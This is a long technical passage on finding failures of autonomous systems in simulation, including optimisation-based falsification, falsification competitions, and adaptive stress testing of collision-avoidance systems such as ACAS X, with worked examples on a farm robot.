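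Waymo has published little that would let outsiders judge the model's accuracy. Its February announcement shows many example scenes but gives no benchmark results or independent evaluations. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports Waymo's later claim that internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date, but gives no figures. In an August post, Waymo (2026) argued that simulation reveals more rare cases. As of early December 2026, the company appears to have published no paired comparison between this model and real drives.

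Waymo's competitor Waabi reports a realism score of 99.7% for its own simulator, from tests that compare the same drives in simulation and on the road. This is more evidence than Waymo has offered, but Waabi designed the measure itself. If most of the paired drives were uneventful, the score is also weak evidence that the simulator reproduces near-collisions accurately. In the Axios article, the roboticist Missy Cummings says that only testing can show whether world models are good enough, and that companies don't do enough of it.

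Engineers can't stage a tornado for a paired trial, but some unusual scenes need less accuracy than others. To test whether a car stops for an elephant, the simulator mainly has to get the animal's size, distance and appearance right. To test driving through flood water, it also has to get the water's depth and effect on the wheels right, which engineers could check on a flooded test track.

Generating a hazard in a model also doesn't mean that the car can handle it. DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese technology column, reports that Waymo recalled about 3,800 cars in May because some could not avoid standing water. Waymo had presented its simulated flood three months earlier. The recall doesn't prove that the world model was wrong, since Waymo may not have used it to test this situation, or may have found the problem but not yet fixed it. Waymo declined to tell TTNews whether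 it had simulated encounters with stopped school buses, another situation that had led to a recall.

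## Searching for failures by optimisation

When a simulator returns a safety margin for every run, finding a failure becomes a minimisation problem:

$$\min_x \; \rho\big(f(x)\big),$$

where $x$ is the sequence of disturbances, $f(x)$ the run it leads to, and $\rho$ the margin. The search can stop at the first negative margin, so it doesn't have to find the true minimum.

On the farm track, a tester could begin with a short delay on wet ground and change one variable at a time.

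| Run | Reaction delay | Braking | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 2 m/s² | 1.3 m |
| 2 | 0.4 s | 2 m/s² | 0.7 m |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 1.2 m/s² | 0.03 m |
| 4 | 0.5 s | 1.2 m/s² | −0.17 m |

The longer delay lowers the margin by 0.6 m, so the tester keeps it. Weaker braking brings the margin almost to zero, and another tenth of a second of delay produces a failure on the fourth run. Choosing what to change next is much less obvious with fifty variables and no formula, and search methods differ mainly in how they make that choice.

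### Random and evenly spread runs

Any search method has to beat random sampling, which is often harder than it sounds. If a share $p$ of the scenarios fails, random sampling needs $1/p$ runs on average to find a failure. Under the disturbance model for the farm track, 65 runs in 10,000 fail, so the first failure takes about 154 runs. But falsification ignores how likely a scenario is, so the tester can instead draw the delay evenly from 0 to 1 s and the braking evenly from 1 to 4 m/s². A run then fails if the delay exceeds $1.25 - 1/a$, and the share of failing runs is

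$$\frac{1}{3}\int_1^4 \left(\frac{1}{a} - \frac{1}{4}\right) da = \frac{\ln 4 - 0.75}{3} \approx 0.21.$$

Random sampling now needs about five runs, almost as few as the guided search.

Random points tend to clump. Ten random delays have a 35% chance of missing the top tenth of the range. *Latin hypercube sampling* avoids this by dividing each variable's range into as many slices as there are runs and sampling each slice once. It spreads each variable evenly, but it can still miss a particular combination, such as a long delay on mud.

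### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

Simulated annealing takes a random walk through the scenarios. At each step, the program changes the current scenario $x$ slightly to get $x'$ and simulates it. If the margin falls, the program moves to $x'$. If the margin rises, it still moves with probability

$$e^{-\beta\,(\rho(x') - \rho(x))}.$$

The number $\beta$ starts small and grows during the search. Suppose the search has reached the third run in the table and tries a delay of 0.3 s, which raises the margin by 0.2 m. With $\beta = 5$ it accepts this backward step 37% of the time, and with $\beta = 50$ it almost never does. Early backward steps help the search leave a region where no run fails but every small change makes the robot safer.

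Evolutionary search keeps a population of scenarios. It combines those with the lowest margins (crossover), changes some values at random (mutation), and simulates the offspring. For example, a delay of 0.6 s with braking of 3 m/s² leaves a margin of 0.63 m, and a delay of 0.1 s with braking of 1.1 m/s² leaves 0.48 m. An offspring with the 0.6 s delay and the 1.1 m/s² braking fails by 0.52 m. A popular variant, CMA-ES, draws each generation from a normal distribution over scenarios, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the worst runs.

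Both methods need only the margin from the simulator at the end of each run. Corso and colleagues note that evolutionary algorithms are not guaranteed to converge but can work well with very large input spaces. The members of one generation can also be simulated in parallel, whereas each step of simulated annealing has to wait for the previous one to finish.

### Bayesian optimisation and other surrogates

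If each run takes minutes, it is worth spending some computation on choosing the next one. Bayesian optimisation fits a cheap statistical model, a *surrogate*, to the runs so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process, which gives every untried scenario a predicted margin $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$. The standard deviation is small near scenarios that the tester has already simulated and grows further away. A common rule then picks the scenario with the lowest value of

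$$\mu(x) - \kappa\,\sigma(x),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ favours unexplored scenarios. Take $\kappa = 2$ and two candidates, one with a predicted margin of 0.3 ± 0.05 m and the other with 0.6 ± 0.4 m. They score 0.2 and −0.2, so the rule picks the second although its predicted margin is higher. This makes sense, because the first will almost certainly pass, whereas the second has about a 7% chance of failing. The program simulates the chosen scenario, updates the surrogate and chooses again.

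Bayesian optimisation handles simulators that give different results for the same input well. But the computation needed for an ordinary Gaussian process surrogate grows with the cube of the number of runs. With many variables, almost every scenario is also far from all previous runs, so the surrogate's predictions are uncertain nearly everywhere. Corso and colleagues describe one remedy, fitting separate local models in promising regions.

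A neural network can also serve as a surrogate. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, built one for an annual drone-testing competition. According to the organisers' *Competition Overview*, entrants place static obstacles in the path of a simulated drone to make its obstacle-avoidance software crash or fly unsafely. A test counts as critical if the drone comes within 1.5 m of an obstacle. Slides from Tessolve (2025) on the same problem give the time to evaluate 1,000 tests as about 100 hours in the full simulator and 65 seconds with a neural network.

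The team simulated 2,716 random layouts for one straight flight and used them to develop the network. For a new mission, they shifted and rotated one stretch of the route to match that flight, and used the network to screen candidate layouts. Of the next 900 simulations, 375 (42%) were critical, compared with about 10% of the random layouts. This comparison favours the network because it leaves out the initial simulations and the two rates come from different missions. With the initial simulations included, 640 of 3,616 (18%) were critical, which is still an improvement. The improvement would grow if the same network were used for more missions.

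The network's typical error was 0.5 m on flights like those it was trained on, but about 1.4 m on two missions whose routes cross the obstacle area more than once. The larger error is nearly as large as the 1.5 m threshold. A surrogate with errors this large can help to choose simulation runs but can't replace them.

### Trees of states and gradients

A *rapidly exploring random tree* builds runs one step at a time and reuses their beginnings:

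1. Pick a random target state, for instance a robot 0.4 m from the person and moving at 1 m/s.
2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to the target.
3. Choose a disturbance, such as a wheel slip, that pushes this state towards the target.
4. Simulate one step, add the new state to the tree and start again.

The search ends when a new state violates the safety property. The method suits problems in which a failure requires a long chain of events, because the program can branch off from the middle of a promising run. But it needs access to the simulator's state and a way to restart from any point. If the simulator can't do that, the program has to replay the run from the start, which works only if the same disturbances always give the same result.

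The tree also depends on what counts as "closest". A robot that has stopped 0.5 m from the person seems close to the target state above but can't reach it with its brakes on. Corso and colleagues describe a version that uses estimated travel time between states instead of distance.

Gradient search needs the most access. If the simulator is *differentiable*, it can calculate how the margin responds to a small change in each variable. On the track, the derivatives are

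$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} = -2, \qquad \frac{\partial \rho}{\partial a} = \frac{2}{a^2}.$$

The program starts from a delay of 0.4 s and braking of 2 m/s². At each step, it multiplies the derivative of the margin with respect to each variable by a step size of 0.1 and subtracts the result from that variable. The first step gives 0.6 s and 1.95 m/s², with a margin of 0.27 m. The second gives 0.8 s and 1.90 m/s², which fails by 0.15 m.

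A differentiable simulator can compute all the derivatives in one backward pass, even for the thousands of pixels in a camera image. Without one, the tester needs an extra run to estimate each derivative, so the benefit is small when there are only two variables. However, the calculation must also pass through the robot's software, so the tester can no longer treat the system as a black box. Where the margin is flat, as with contact force before anything touches, the derivatives are zero and don't show which way to search.

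The table summarises when each method is a sensible choice. The numbers of variables are rules of thumb.

| Method | Access needed | Variables | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random or Latin hypercube | Final margin, or just pass or fail | Any number, if failures are not too rare | Any, since all runs can go in parallel |
| Simulated annealing | Final margin | Up to dozens | Seconds, because it needs many runs in sequence |
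| Evolutionary search | Final margin | Dozens to hundreds | Seconds, or minutes with many machines |
| Bayesian optimisation | Final margin, which may be noisy | Up to about 20 | Minutes to hours |
| Random tree | State at every step, with restart or exact replay | Many disturbances over time, but few state variables | Cheap single steps |
| Gradient search | Derivatives through simulator and software | Thousands | Any, if the backward pass fits in memory |

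### Mapping the boundary between success and failure

After finding one failure, the engineer still needs to find where safe operation ends. On wet ground with braking of 2 m/s², the robot is safe with a delay of 0.5 s and fails at 0.9 s. A tester can try 0.7 s (safe), then 0.8 s (failure), then 0.75 s, where the margin is zero. Each run narrows the gap between safe and failing delays by up to half, so a few more would locate the limit to within 0.01 s. The farmer can then follow an operating rule, such as stopping work when dust pushes the delay above 0.7 s.

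With many variables, the boundary is a surface, and halving along one line doesn't map it. *ROBOGATE* therefore samples in two stages to test a hand-written program that picks up an object and puts it down. In the first stage, it ran 10,000 simulations for each of two robot arms, the Franka Panda and the UR5e, with conditions spread by Latin hypercube sampling. For the Franka, it varied eight properties, including the object's weight, size and friction and the number of obstacles. It then split the range of each continuous variable into ten bins and kept the part where the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. The second stage ran another 10,000 Franka simulations in this narrower region. All 30,000 runs together took less than 14 hours on one graphics card.

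The Franka succeeded in 33% of its runs in the first stage and 64% in the second. From the combined data, the study fitted a formula for the friction $\mu^*$ at which the Franka has an even chance of success with an object of $m$ kilograms:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m}.$$

A 100 g object needs a friction coefficient of about 0.43. For 1 kg the formula gives 0.82, but the paper's text states 0.62, so anyone using the limit should refit it from the data. An even chance of success is also a very low standard for an operating limit, and an engineer would want the curve for 99% success.

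It is less clear that the second stage was worth the extra runs. A risk model trained on both stages ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one 78.0% of the time, compared with 75.4% for a model trained on the first stage alone. The combined model was trained on twice as many Franka runs, so some of the gain may come from the extra data and not from where the runs were. The study's figure for sampling only near the boundary is an estimate. The second stage also covered just 31% of the boundary region, less than expected. One likely reason is that the ranges of the variables were set separately. If the limit on friction depends on weight, as the formula implies, the boundary cuts diagonally through the box formed by these ranges, and much of the box lies far from it.

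*ROBOGATE* later ran 10,000 simulations on each of two more arms, the UR3e and the UR10e. Success rates ranged from 10% for the UR3e to 74% for the UR5e. The UR3e's low rate reflects the set-up, since its reach is 0.5 m and the centre of the workspace was about 0.5 m away. A failure map is useful only if the robot could plausibly do the job. Similarly, the seven AI policies in the study failed all 68 of its fixed test scenarios, so there was no boundary between success and failure to map. None of these results includes trials on a physical arm.

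### Keeping the worst case in every cell

*Quality-diversity search* looks for many different bad runs at once. The tester chooses a few features, such as the type of ground and the length of the delay, and divides their ranges into cells. The program takes a scenario from a random occupied cell, changes it slightly and simulates it. If the new run falls in an empty cell, or has a lower margin than the run already there, the program stores it. Each occupied cell holds the worst run found so far for its combination of features.

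For the farm track, with three delays and three kinds of ground, the finished archive would be the table of nine margins from the opening example. It shows three failing cells and two near misses, whereas an ordinary minimiser would return only the long delay on mud. The near misses are the short delay on mud (0.1 m) and the long delay on dry ground (0.2 m). Safe scenarios in the archive can also lead to failures, since a small change to a safe run in one cell may produce a failure in the next. But five features with ten divisions each give 100,000 cells, and most would stay empty if each run took six minutes.

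There is little evidence on how this kind of search compares with others for testing robots. DeepHyperion-UAV, an entrant in the 2024 drone competition, used it under the name illumination search. When Shrinah and colleagues rescored the entries, 14 of its 34 tests over three missions were critical, and it tied for third among the seven entrants. In 2026, an entrant called TLQD produced by far the most varied flights, but only 21 of its 60 scored tests were critical, compared with 43 of 56 for the winner. A tester with a fixed budget probably has to accept finding fewer failures in order to find more kinds of them.

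### What the competitions show

The longest-running comparison of falsification tools is an annual competition called ARCH-COMP. Under the rules described in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026), each tool normally gets ten tries at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per try, on models of cars, an aircraft and other machines. The competition counts simulations rather than hours because the teams use different computers. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) notes that the tools in the 2024 edition succeeded about equally often but differed considerably in how many simulations they needed.

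In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026) compared three methods on 21 requirements: random sampling, the best 2025 tool for each requirement, and their own search, in which a language model proposes each input. The table shows the average number of simulations in successful tries for six of the requirements. Their search had a limit of 100 simulations per try.

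| Requirement | Random | Best 2025 tool | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car's speed stays below 120 for 20 s | None found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| Engine stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Car stays in fourth gear for 2.5 s after shifting | 932 (3 of 10 tries) | 2.4 | None found |
| If the engine turns slowly, speed stays below 50 for 8 s | 251 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Last two of five cars regularly keep their distance | None found | 177 | 59 (5 of 10 tries) |
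| Timed rule linking the gaps between five cars | 28.5 | 31.4 | 17.1 |

Random sampling does better than one might expect. In *ARCH-COMP 2025* (Khandait, 2025), it found a violation in all ten tries for 12 of the 17 requirements it was tested on. The zeros recorded for four other requirements mean only that it wasn't tested on them. The best tool, FReaK, was usually much faster. It learns a simplified model of the machine's motion, calculates the least safe run that this model allows, and tries that run in the simulator. On 11 of those 12 requirements, FReaK needed fewer than eight simulations, while random sampling needed between 4 and 251.

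Random sampling works poorly on the speed rule because the car needs almost full throttle and no braking to exceed 120 in time, which is one corner of a space with ten variables. Even if only five of the variables had to lie in the extreme tenth of their range, one random input in 100,000 would qualify. The engine-speed rule is much easier to break, and random sampling was the quickest method on it in 2026, when FReaK didn't take part. The Bayesian optimisation entry needed 9.7 simulations, but it begins each search with 100 sampled points, so all its successes on this rule came before the optimisation started.

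Knowing what the variables mean can matter more than the choice of optimiser. A small model, GPT-5 nano, needed about 25 simulations to find a violation of the speed rule when the inputs were only numbered. It needed 1.4 when the prompt stated the rule and named the throttle and brake. The benchmarks are public, so they may also have been in the models' training data. Each proposal from the larger GPT-5 mini took 82 seconds, which is acceptable when a simulation takes six minutes but wasteful when simulations are fast.

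The drone competitions give similar evidence. *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator* (Shrinah and Eder, 2025) describes the overall winner of both 2025 editions, a generator with no optimiser. It placed two obstacles at random within limits that its designers had worked out from the drone's route planner. The first obstacle drew the drone close to one end, and the second blocked its way back, forcing it into an S-shaped path. A simplified simulator, about ten times faster than the full one, then screened the layouts. In the later rescoring, the generator produced 24 critical tests, compared with two from the entrant presented in *TGen-UQ at the ICST 2025 Tool Competition* (2025), which was based on Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning.

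These competitions are only a partial guide to robots in open environments, because the drone's obstacles never move and the ARCH-COMP models have few inputs. Still, the results suggest running a few hundred evenly spread scenarios first, then adding what the engineers know about the robot's weaknesses, and using an optimiser if failures are still rare.

### How a search goes wrong

A search can stall where the margin stops changing. The rule about fourth gear depends on a whole number, so its margin stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the inputs vary. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say these plateaus are why their method failed to break the rule in all ten tries. Restarting from several random points helps if the search is stuck in one region, but fixing a flat margin requires a better measure, such as how close the engine is to the speed at which it changes gear.

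Searches can also return the same failure many times in scenarios that look different. Under the 2026 scoring, Shrinah and colleagues' method produced the most varied obstacles of four tools on every mission, but ranked only third or fourth for variety in the drone's flights. A tester who counts distinct obstacle layouts would overestimate how much of the drone's behaviour the tests had covered, so it is better to measure variety in what the robot does.

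A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. Random sampling found no violation of the speed rule in 15,000 simulations, and simulated annealing with hand-written hints about the throttle and brake found none in ten tries, yet holding the throttle down is enough to break the rule. The runs of a guided search also aren't random draws from the disturbance model, so the tester can't use them directly to bound the failure probability.

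A search tends to find simulator faults because they often produce extreme margins. If a contact error throws the farm robot ten metres through the person, a minimiser will rank this run above any real collision. Approximations inside the search tool can also produce false failures. One ARCH-COMP tool, FalCAuN, checks the signals only at intervals, and the organisers' independent check could not confirm some of the violations it reported. Rerunning each failure with a smaller time step, or in a second simulator, removes many such cases. It will also remove some real failures that depend on exact timing, so a person should review the failures it removes.

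The lowest margin usually lies at the edge of the permitted ranges. In one ARCH-COMP benchmark, a search pushed the throttle so close to its limit of 61.2 degrees that rounding in the results file put the value outside the permitted range. For the same reason, a minimiser on the farm track ends up at the long delay on mud.

Besides narrowing the ranges, the tester can include the probability of the scenario in the search. Corso and colleagues give one formula that subtracts a multiple of it from the margin:

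$$\rho(x) - \lambda\,p(x).$$

On the farm track, no value of $\lambda$ gives the lowest score to the most likely failure, the medium delay on mud. It scores lower than the long delay only if $\lambda$ exceeds 200, but once $\lambda$ is above about 4, the most common run, a safe stop on dry ground, scores lowest. Their other formula avoids this problem by using the margin while a run is safe and $-p(x)$ once it fails. The search then looks first for a failure and then for a likely one, and its minimum on the track is the medium delay on mud.

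## Searching for the most likely failure step by step

*Adaptive stress testing* chooses a scenario's disturbances one time step at a time, whereas most optimisers choose them all at once and get the result only when the run ends. A learning program, the *adversary*, controls everything the tester may vary. At each time step it picks a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's next step, and the robot's software responds. The adversary improves by reinforcement learning, so over many runs it becomes more likely to make the choices that led to a higher total reward.

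*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) rewards the adversary for plausible disturbances as well as for failures. Otherwise the adversary could cause a failure just by making an oncoming car swerve into the robot's lane at the last moment.

### The reward

The reward at each step is

$$
r_t = \begin{cases}
R & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\
-d & \text{if the run ends safely} \\
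\log p(x_t \mid s_t) & \text{while the run continues.}
\end{cases}
$$

Here $R$ is a fixed bonus, and the miss distance $d$ is how far the run stayed from a failure. The last line contains the probability of disturbance $x_t$ in state $s_t$ under the disturbance model. With natural logarithms, a disturbance with a probability of 90% lowers the adversary's reward by 0.1, and one with a probability of 1% lowers it by 4.6.

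Reinforcement learning maximises the sum of these rewards. For a run that fails after $T$ disturbances, the sum is

$$
R + \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) \;=\; R + \log \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} p(x_t \mid s_t).
$$

The product is the probability of the whole path if each disturbance depends only on the current state. Every failing path gets the same bonus, and the logarithm increases with probability, so the failing path with the highest reward is also the most probable one.

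The farm track fits this scheme if the camera has two early chances to detect the person and a 10% probability of missing them each time. One miss causes the medium delay and two misses cause the long one. The probability of the medium delay on mud is then 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0045, the same 45 in 10,000 as before, and its logarithm is −3.0 − 2.3 − 0.1 = −5.4.

The bonus has to be large enough to make failing worthwhile. The table compares three invented paths.

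| Path | Log probability | Miss distance | Total with no bonus | Total with a bonus of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely failure | −40 | – | −40 | 60 |
| Likelier failure | −12 | – | −12 | 88 |
| Safe run | −3 | 5 | −8 | −8 |

With no bonus, the safe run scores highest, so the adversary would learn to leave the robot alone. With any bonus above 4, the likelier failure scores highest, and with any bonus above 32, both failures score higher than the safe run. The likelier failure scores 28 more than the other, whatever the bonus, which means it is about 1.4 trillion times as probable.

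The unit of distance also matters. If the 5 is in metres and the tester switches to centimetres, the safe run's total becomes −503, and both failures score higher even without a bonus.

In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues started with a reward of zero for a failure and minus infinity for any safe run. This reward has the right maximum but gives the search no guidance until it finds a failure, so they added the miss distance to it.

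### Tree search over random seeds

Many simulators don't let a tester see or set their internal state. Lee and colleagues received the aircraft software they tested as a compiled program with a hidden memory, so they controlled only the simulator's random-number generator. At each step, the adversary picks a *seed*, a number that starts the generator. The same seed always produces the same "random" disturbance, so the adversary can return to an earlier moment by restarting the simulator and replaying the seeds that led there. After each step, the simulator has to report only the probability of the disturbance, the miss distance and whether a failure occurred.

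Monte Carlo tree search, a method that became known through programs for the game of Go, explores these sequences of seeds:

1. The program starts at the beginning of the run and follows seeds it has already tried. Now and then it adds a new one.
2. When it reaches a point that is not yet in the tree, it adds that point.
3. It finishes the run with random seeds, which amounts to ordinary simulation from the disturbance model.
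4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average for every seed along the path through the tree.

When choosing among seeds it has already tried, the program takes the one with the highest value of

$$
Q + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}},
$$

where $Q$ is the average total reward after that seed, $N$ is the number of visits to this point in the run, and $n$ is the number of times the program has tried the seed there. The constant $c$ sets how strongly the search favours neglected seeds. With $c = 100$, a seed that averages −20 after 50 tries scores 8, and one that averages −60 after two tries scores 81. The program tries the second again, since two tries say little about it.

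There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the program also limits how fast it adds new ones. Without a limit, it would keep trying new seeds and gather little information about any of them. With the settings for the aircraft tests, a point in the tree could have about 25 seeds after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000. The program also records the best run it has found, and an engineer can replay that run exactly from its seeds.

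The drawback is that neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. Seed 41 may produce a gentle turn and seed 42 a violent one, so the program can't make a promising disturbance slightly stronger by adjusting the seed. Replaying is also unreliable for non-deterministic systems such as the farm weeding robot.

### Neural networks as adversaries

In the deep-learning variants, the adversary is a neural network that takes in the state of the simulation and outputs the next disturbance. It can adjust a disturbance by small amounts and apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. But the tester has to be able to set disturbances directly, and the network needs observations as input. If the simulation's state is hidden, a network with a memory of earlier observations can partly make up for the missing information.

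*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) compared tree search with a neural network in a simulation of a car with noisy sensors approaching a pedestrian crossing. The neural network found failures more efficiently, and those failures were more likely to occur.

Training takes many runs, which is a problem when the simulator is slow. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) uses the *backward algorithm*, which starts training near the end of a known failure and gradually moves the starting point back. The known failure can come from a faster simulator, so the adversary doesn't have to find it in the slow one.

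### Near collisions with ACAS X

The best-documented use of adaptive stress testing is on ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to replace the older TCAS. Both systems tell pilots to climb, descend or level off, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. Lee and colleagues, who were on the team that validated ACAS X, tested prototypes during development. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, with the same limits of 500 and 100 feet as in the earlier rule.

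The adversary controlled the maneuvers pilots would make without instructions from ACAS X, such as turning or changing their rate of climb. The probabilities of these maneuvers came from a model based on radar records of American airspace. Simulated pilots followed an initial ACAS X instruction after five seconds and any follow-up instruction after three. For each starting position, the tree search used 2,000 iterations with two aircraft or 1,000 with three.

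The search found 18 near collisions in 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 in 100 three-aircraft encounters. With the same computing time, random sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to a conflict, and the adversary then made them worse, so the 18% and 25% are not failure probabilities. A separate evaluation simulated about six million encounters with a later version of ACAS X and found that the probability of a near collision was about 1.7 in 10,000.

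Timing caused several of the two-aircraft cases. In one, ACAS X told the pilot of the higher aircraft to climb. During the pilot's five-second delay, the two aircraft crossed in altitude, so the pilot began the climb from below the other aircraft. ACAS X reversed the instruction, but another delay followed, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter.

In other cases, a pilot flew hard against the instruction before obeying it, turned unusually fast, or suddenly climbed or dived towards an aircraft that was about to pass at a safe height. Most near collisions combined several such causes.

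Some failures with three aircraft happened because there was too little room, for example when one aircraft was caught between another below it and a third descending from above. A more useful finding was a problem with how ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from the other two stays level while they climb or descend around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X gave them all the same climb rate to follow. They followed it and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem, and the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

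Lee and colleagues judged many of the cases to be very rare in real flights. Pilots seldom accelerate towards a passing aircraft, and the real system warns them about nearby traffic before it gives any instruction. The simulator left out these warnings, so it probably made sudden manoeuvres too likely. But its sensors were noiseless and its pilots always obeyed, which makes collisions easier to avoid than in reality. ACAS X could prevent some of the remaining cases by intervening earlier, but this would cause more unnecessary alerts.

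The search found no near collision in the other 82 two-aircraft encounters. Either none was possible from those starting positions, or the search missed one. The number of near collisions found was still growing with computing time, so some of the 82 encounters probably could have led to one.

### Comparing two systems

When a new system replaces an old one, engineers also want to know where the new one does worse. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, run two simulators side by side, one with each system, and feed both the same seeds. The adversary earns the most when the new system fails and the old one doesn't. Its total is then

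$$
R + d_2 + \log p_1 + \log p_2,
$$

where $d_2$ is the old system's miss distance, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two paths. If both systems fail, the bonus cancels out.

The 2020 study searched 2,700 two-aircraft encounters this way and kept the ten best paths from each. With ACAS X as the system under test and TCAS as the baseline, 28 of the 27,000 paths contained near collisions, and these came from 10 starting positions. With the roles reversed, 39 paths did, from 22 starting positions. Paths from the same start may be nearly identical, so it is better to compare the numbers of starting positions. If the two systems were equally prone to such failures, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The result supports the view that ACAS X is safer, but the large random simulations are much stronger evidence.

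ACAS X tends to alert later than TCAS. This avoids unnecessary alerts, but it sometimes left too little time when an aircraft was turning and climbing fast. TCAS had trouble with reversals. In one encounter, it gave its first instructions just as the aircraft crossed in altitude, so obeying them brought the aircraft closer together. It then reversed the instructions, but the aircraft crossed again before the pilots responded, and a third crossing ended in a near collision. In the same encounter, ACAS X alerted slightly earlier and kept to its first instructions.

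Maximizing the reward doesn't quite find the most likely difference between the systems, because the reward includes $d_2$. If distances are in feet, a path on which the old system keeps the aircraft 2,000 feet apart gains 1,000 more points from this term than one on which it keeps them 1,000 feet apart. The log densities reported for individual near collisions range from about −43 to −8, so the distance can easily outweigh the path's likelihood. The same seed can also produce different disturbances once the two simulations diverge. A near collision in only one of them may then be partly due to differences in what the pilots did, so an engineer should replay the same pilot commands on both systems where possible.

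Differential testing is also useful after software updates. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) notes that a small change in one part of a driving system can cause unsafe behaviour elsewhere that goes undetected without systematic tests. Comparing the old and new versions can also help separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones, since a collision that the old version avoids under the same conditions was avoidable. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that distinguishes errors in the system under test from errors in its environment.

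### Drones, cars, robot arms and ships

Lipkis, Lee and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs*, tested a version of ACAS X for small drones and found that a neural-network adversary performed significantly better than tree search. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, report that the trained adversary produced a failure in 97% of its runs, though this figure is again not a failure probability.

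In tests of self-driving cars, the method often returned failures of little use. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* notes that it tends to find unavoidable failures and rediscover the same types. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to find driving manoeuvres that make other vehicles crash. They compared it with existing methods on efficiency and diversity of failures, and concluded that it can be an effective testing tool.

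*RoboFail* (2024) applies reinforcement learning to robot arms, using an adversary that changes the scene around a trained policy. It treats the adversary's preferences among these changes as the probabilities of each type of failure. These probabilities show where the policy is weak, but not how often it will fail in use, because the adversary may strongly prefer a lighting change that hardly ever happens in the robot's workplace.

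*Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) covers driving, robot arms and a four-legged robot. Its method uses many easy-to-run simulations and a few results from the target system to choose what to test next, favouring failures that are likely and different from each other. It found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other adaptive methods.

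In the newest study, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (November 2026), Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues trained an adversary to steer two ships into the path of a third, which had a simple collision-avoidance program. The adversary saw only part of the simulator's state. They trained three kinds of adversary five times each, and a typical training run took more than five days on 64 processor cores. On average, an adversary with a memory caused collisions in 66.8% of 100 traffic situations, a similar one without a memory in 65.2%, and a third type of learner in 51.8%. The gap between the first two is smaller than the variation between training runs, so it is weak evidence that memory helps.

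The scores also come from the situations used in training. The program under test could respond to only one ship at a time, a weakness the researchers already knew about. In some situations no adversary caused a collision, for instance because the other ships were too slow or too far away.

Changing the program to turn left instead of right reduced the share of collisions from 68% to 19%, but it rose to 55% after the adversary had trained against both versions. An engineer who reused the old adversary after an update could easily mistake the drop for an improvement in safety, so a fair comparison requires retraining the adversary for each version.

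### Whether the most likely failure matters most

Searching for likely failures avoids absurd ones, but the result depends on how the tester describes the environment. Suppose an engineer divides the mud on the farm track into five grades, each with a probability of 1% and each slippery enough to cause a failure with the medium delay. The 45 failures in 10,000 runs are then split evenly among five scenarios, 9 in each. The most likely failure becomes the long delay on wet ground, with 15, even though the farm is the same and mud still accounts for 50 of the 65 failures.

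Continuous variables cause a further problem, because an exact value has only a density, meaning a probability per unit. For example, two failures with a delay of 0.9 s might have braking of 1 m/s² and 2 m/s², with densities of 0.04 and 0.02 per m/s². The first then looks twice as likely. But the tester could instead describe the ground by the braking distance, $b = 2/a$. Converting a density from $a$ to $b$ multiplies it by $a^2/2$, which gives 0.02 and 0.04 per metre. Now the second failure looks twice as likely, although the two descriptions contain the same information.

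When paths differ in length, the choice of units also matters, because it can make the search favour long paths or short ones. Sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 m has a peak density of about 4 per metre, whose logarithm is +1.4, so each extra step with little noise raises the adversary's reward. In centimetres, the peak density is about 0.04 and its logarithm is −3.2, so each extra step lowers the reward.

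Lipkis and Agogino argue that the density of a single failure is not meaningful in absolute or relative terms, and that people can easily misread it as a sign of very low risk. The altitude-crossing case with ACAS X has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸, which doesn't mean it happens once in 200 million billion flights. Countless slightly different flights would end the same way, and their combined probability could be far higher. Lipkis and Agogino's objection to relative comparisons seems a little too strong, since density can still help to choose between two similar paths under the same model, although it can't show which *kind* of failure is more common.

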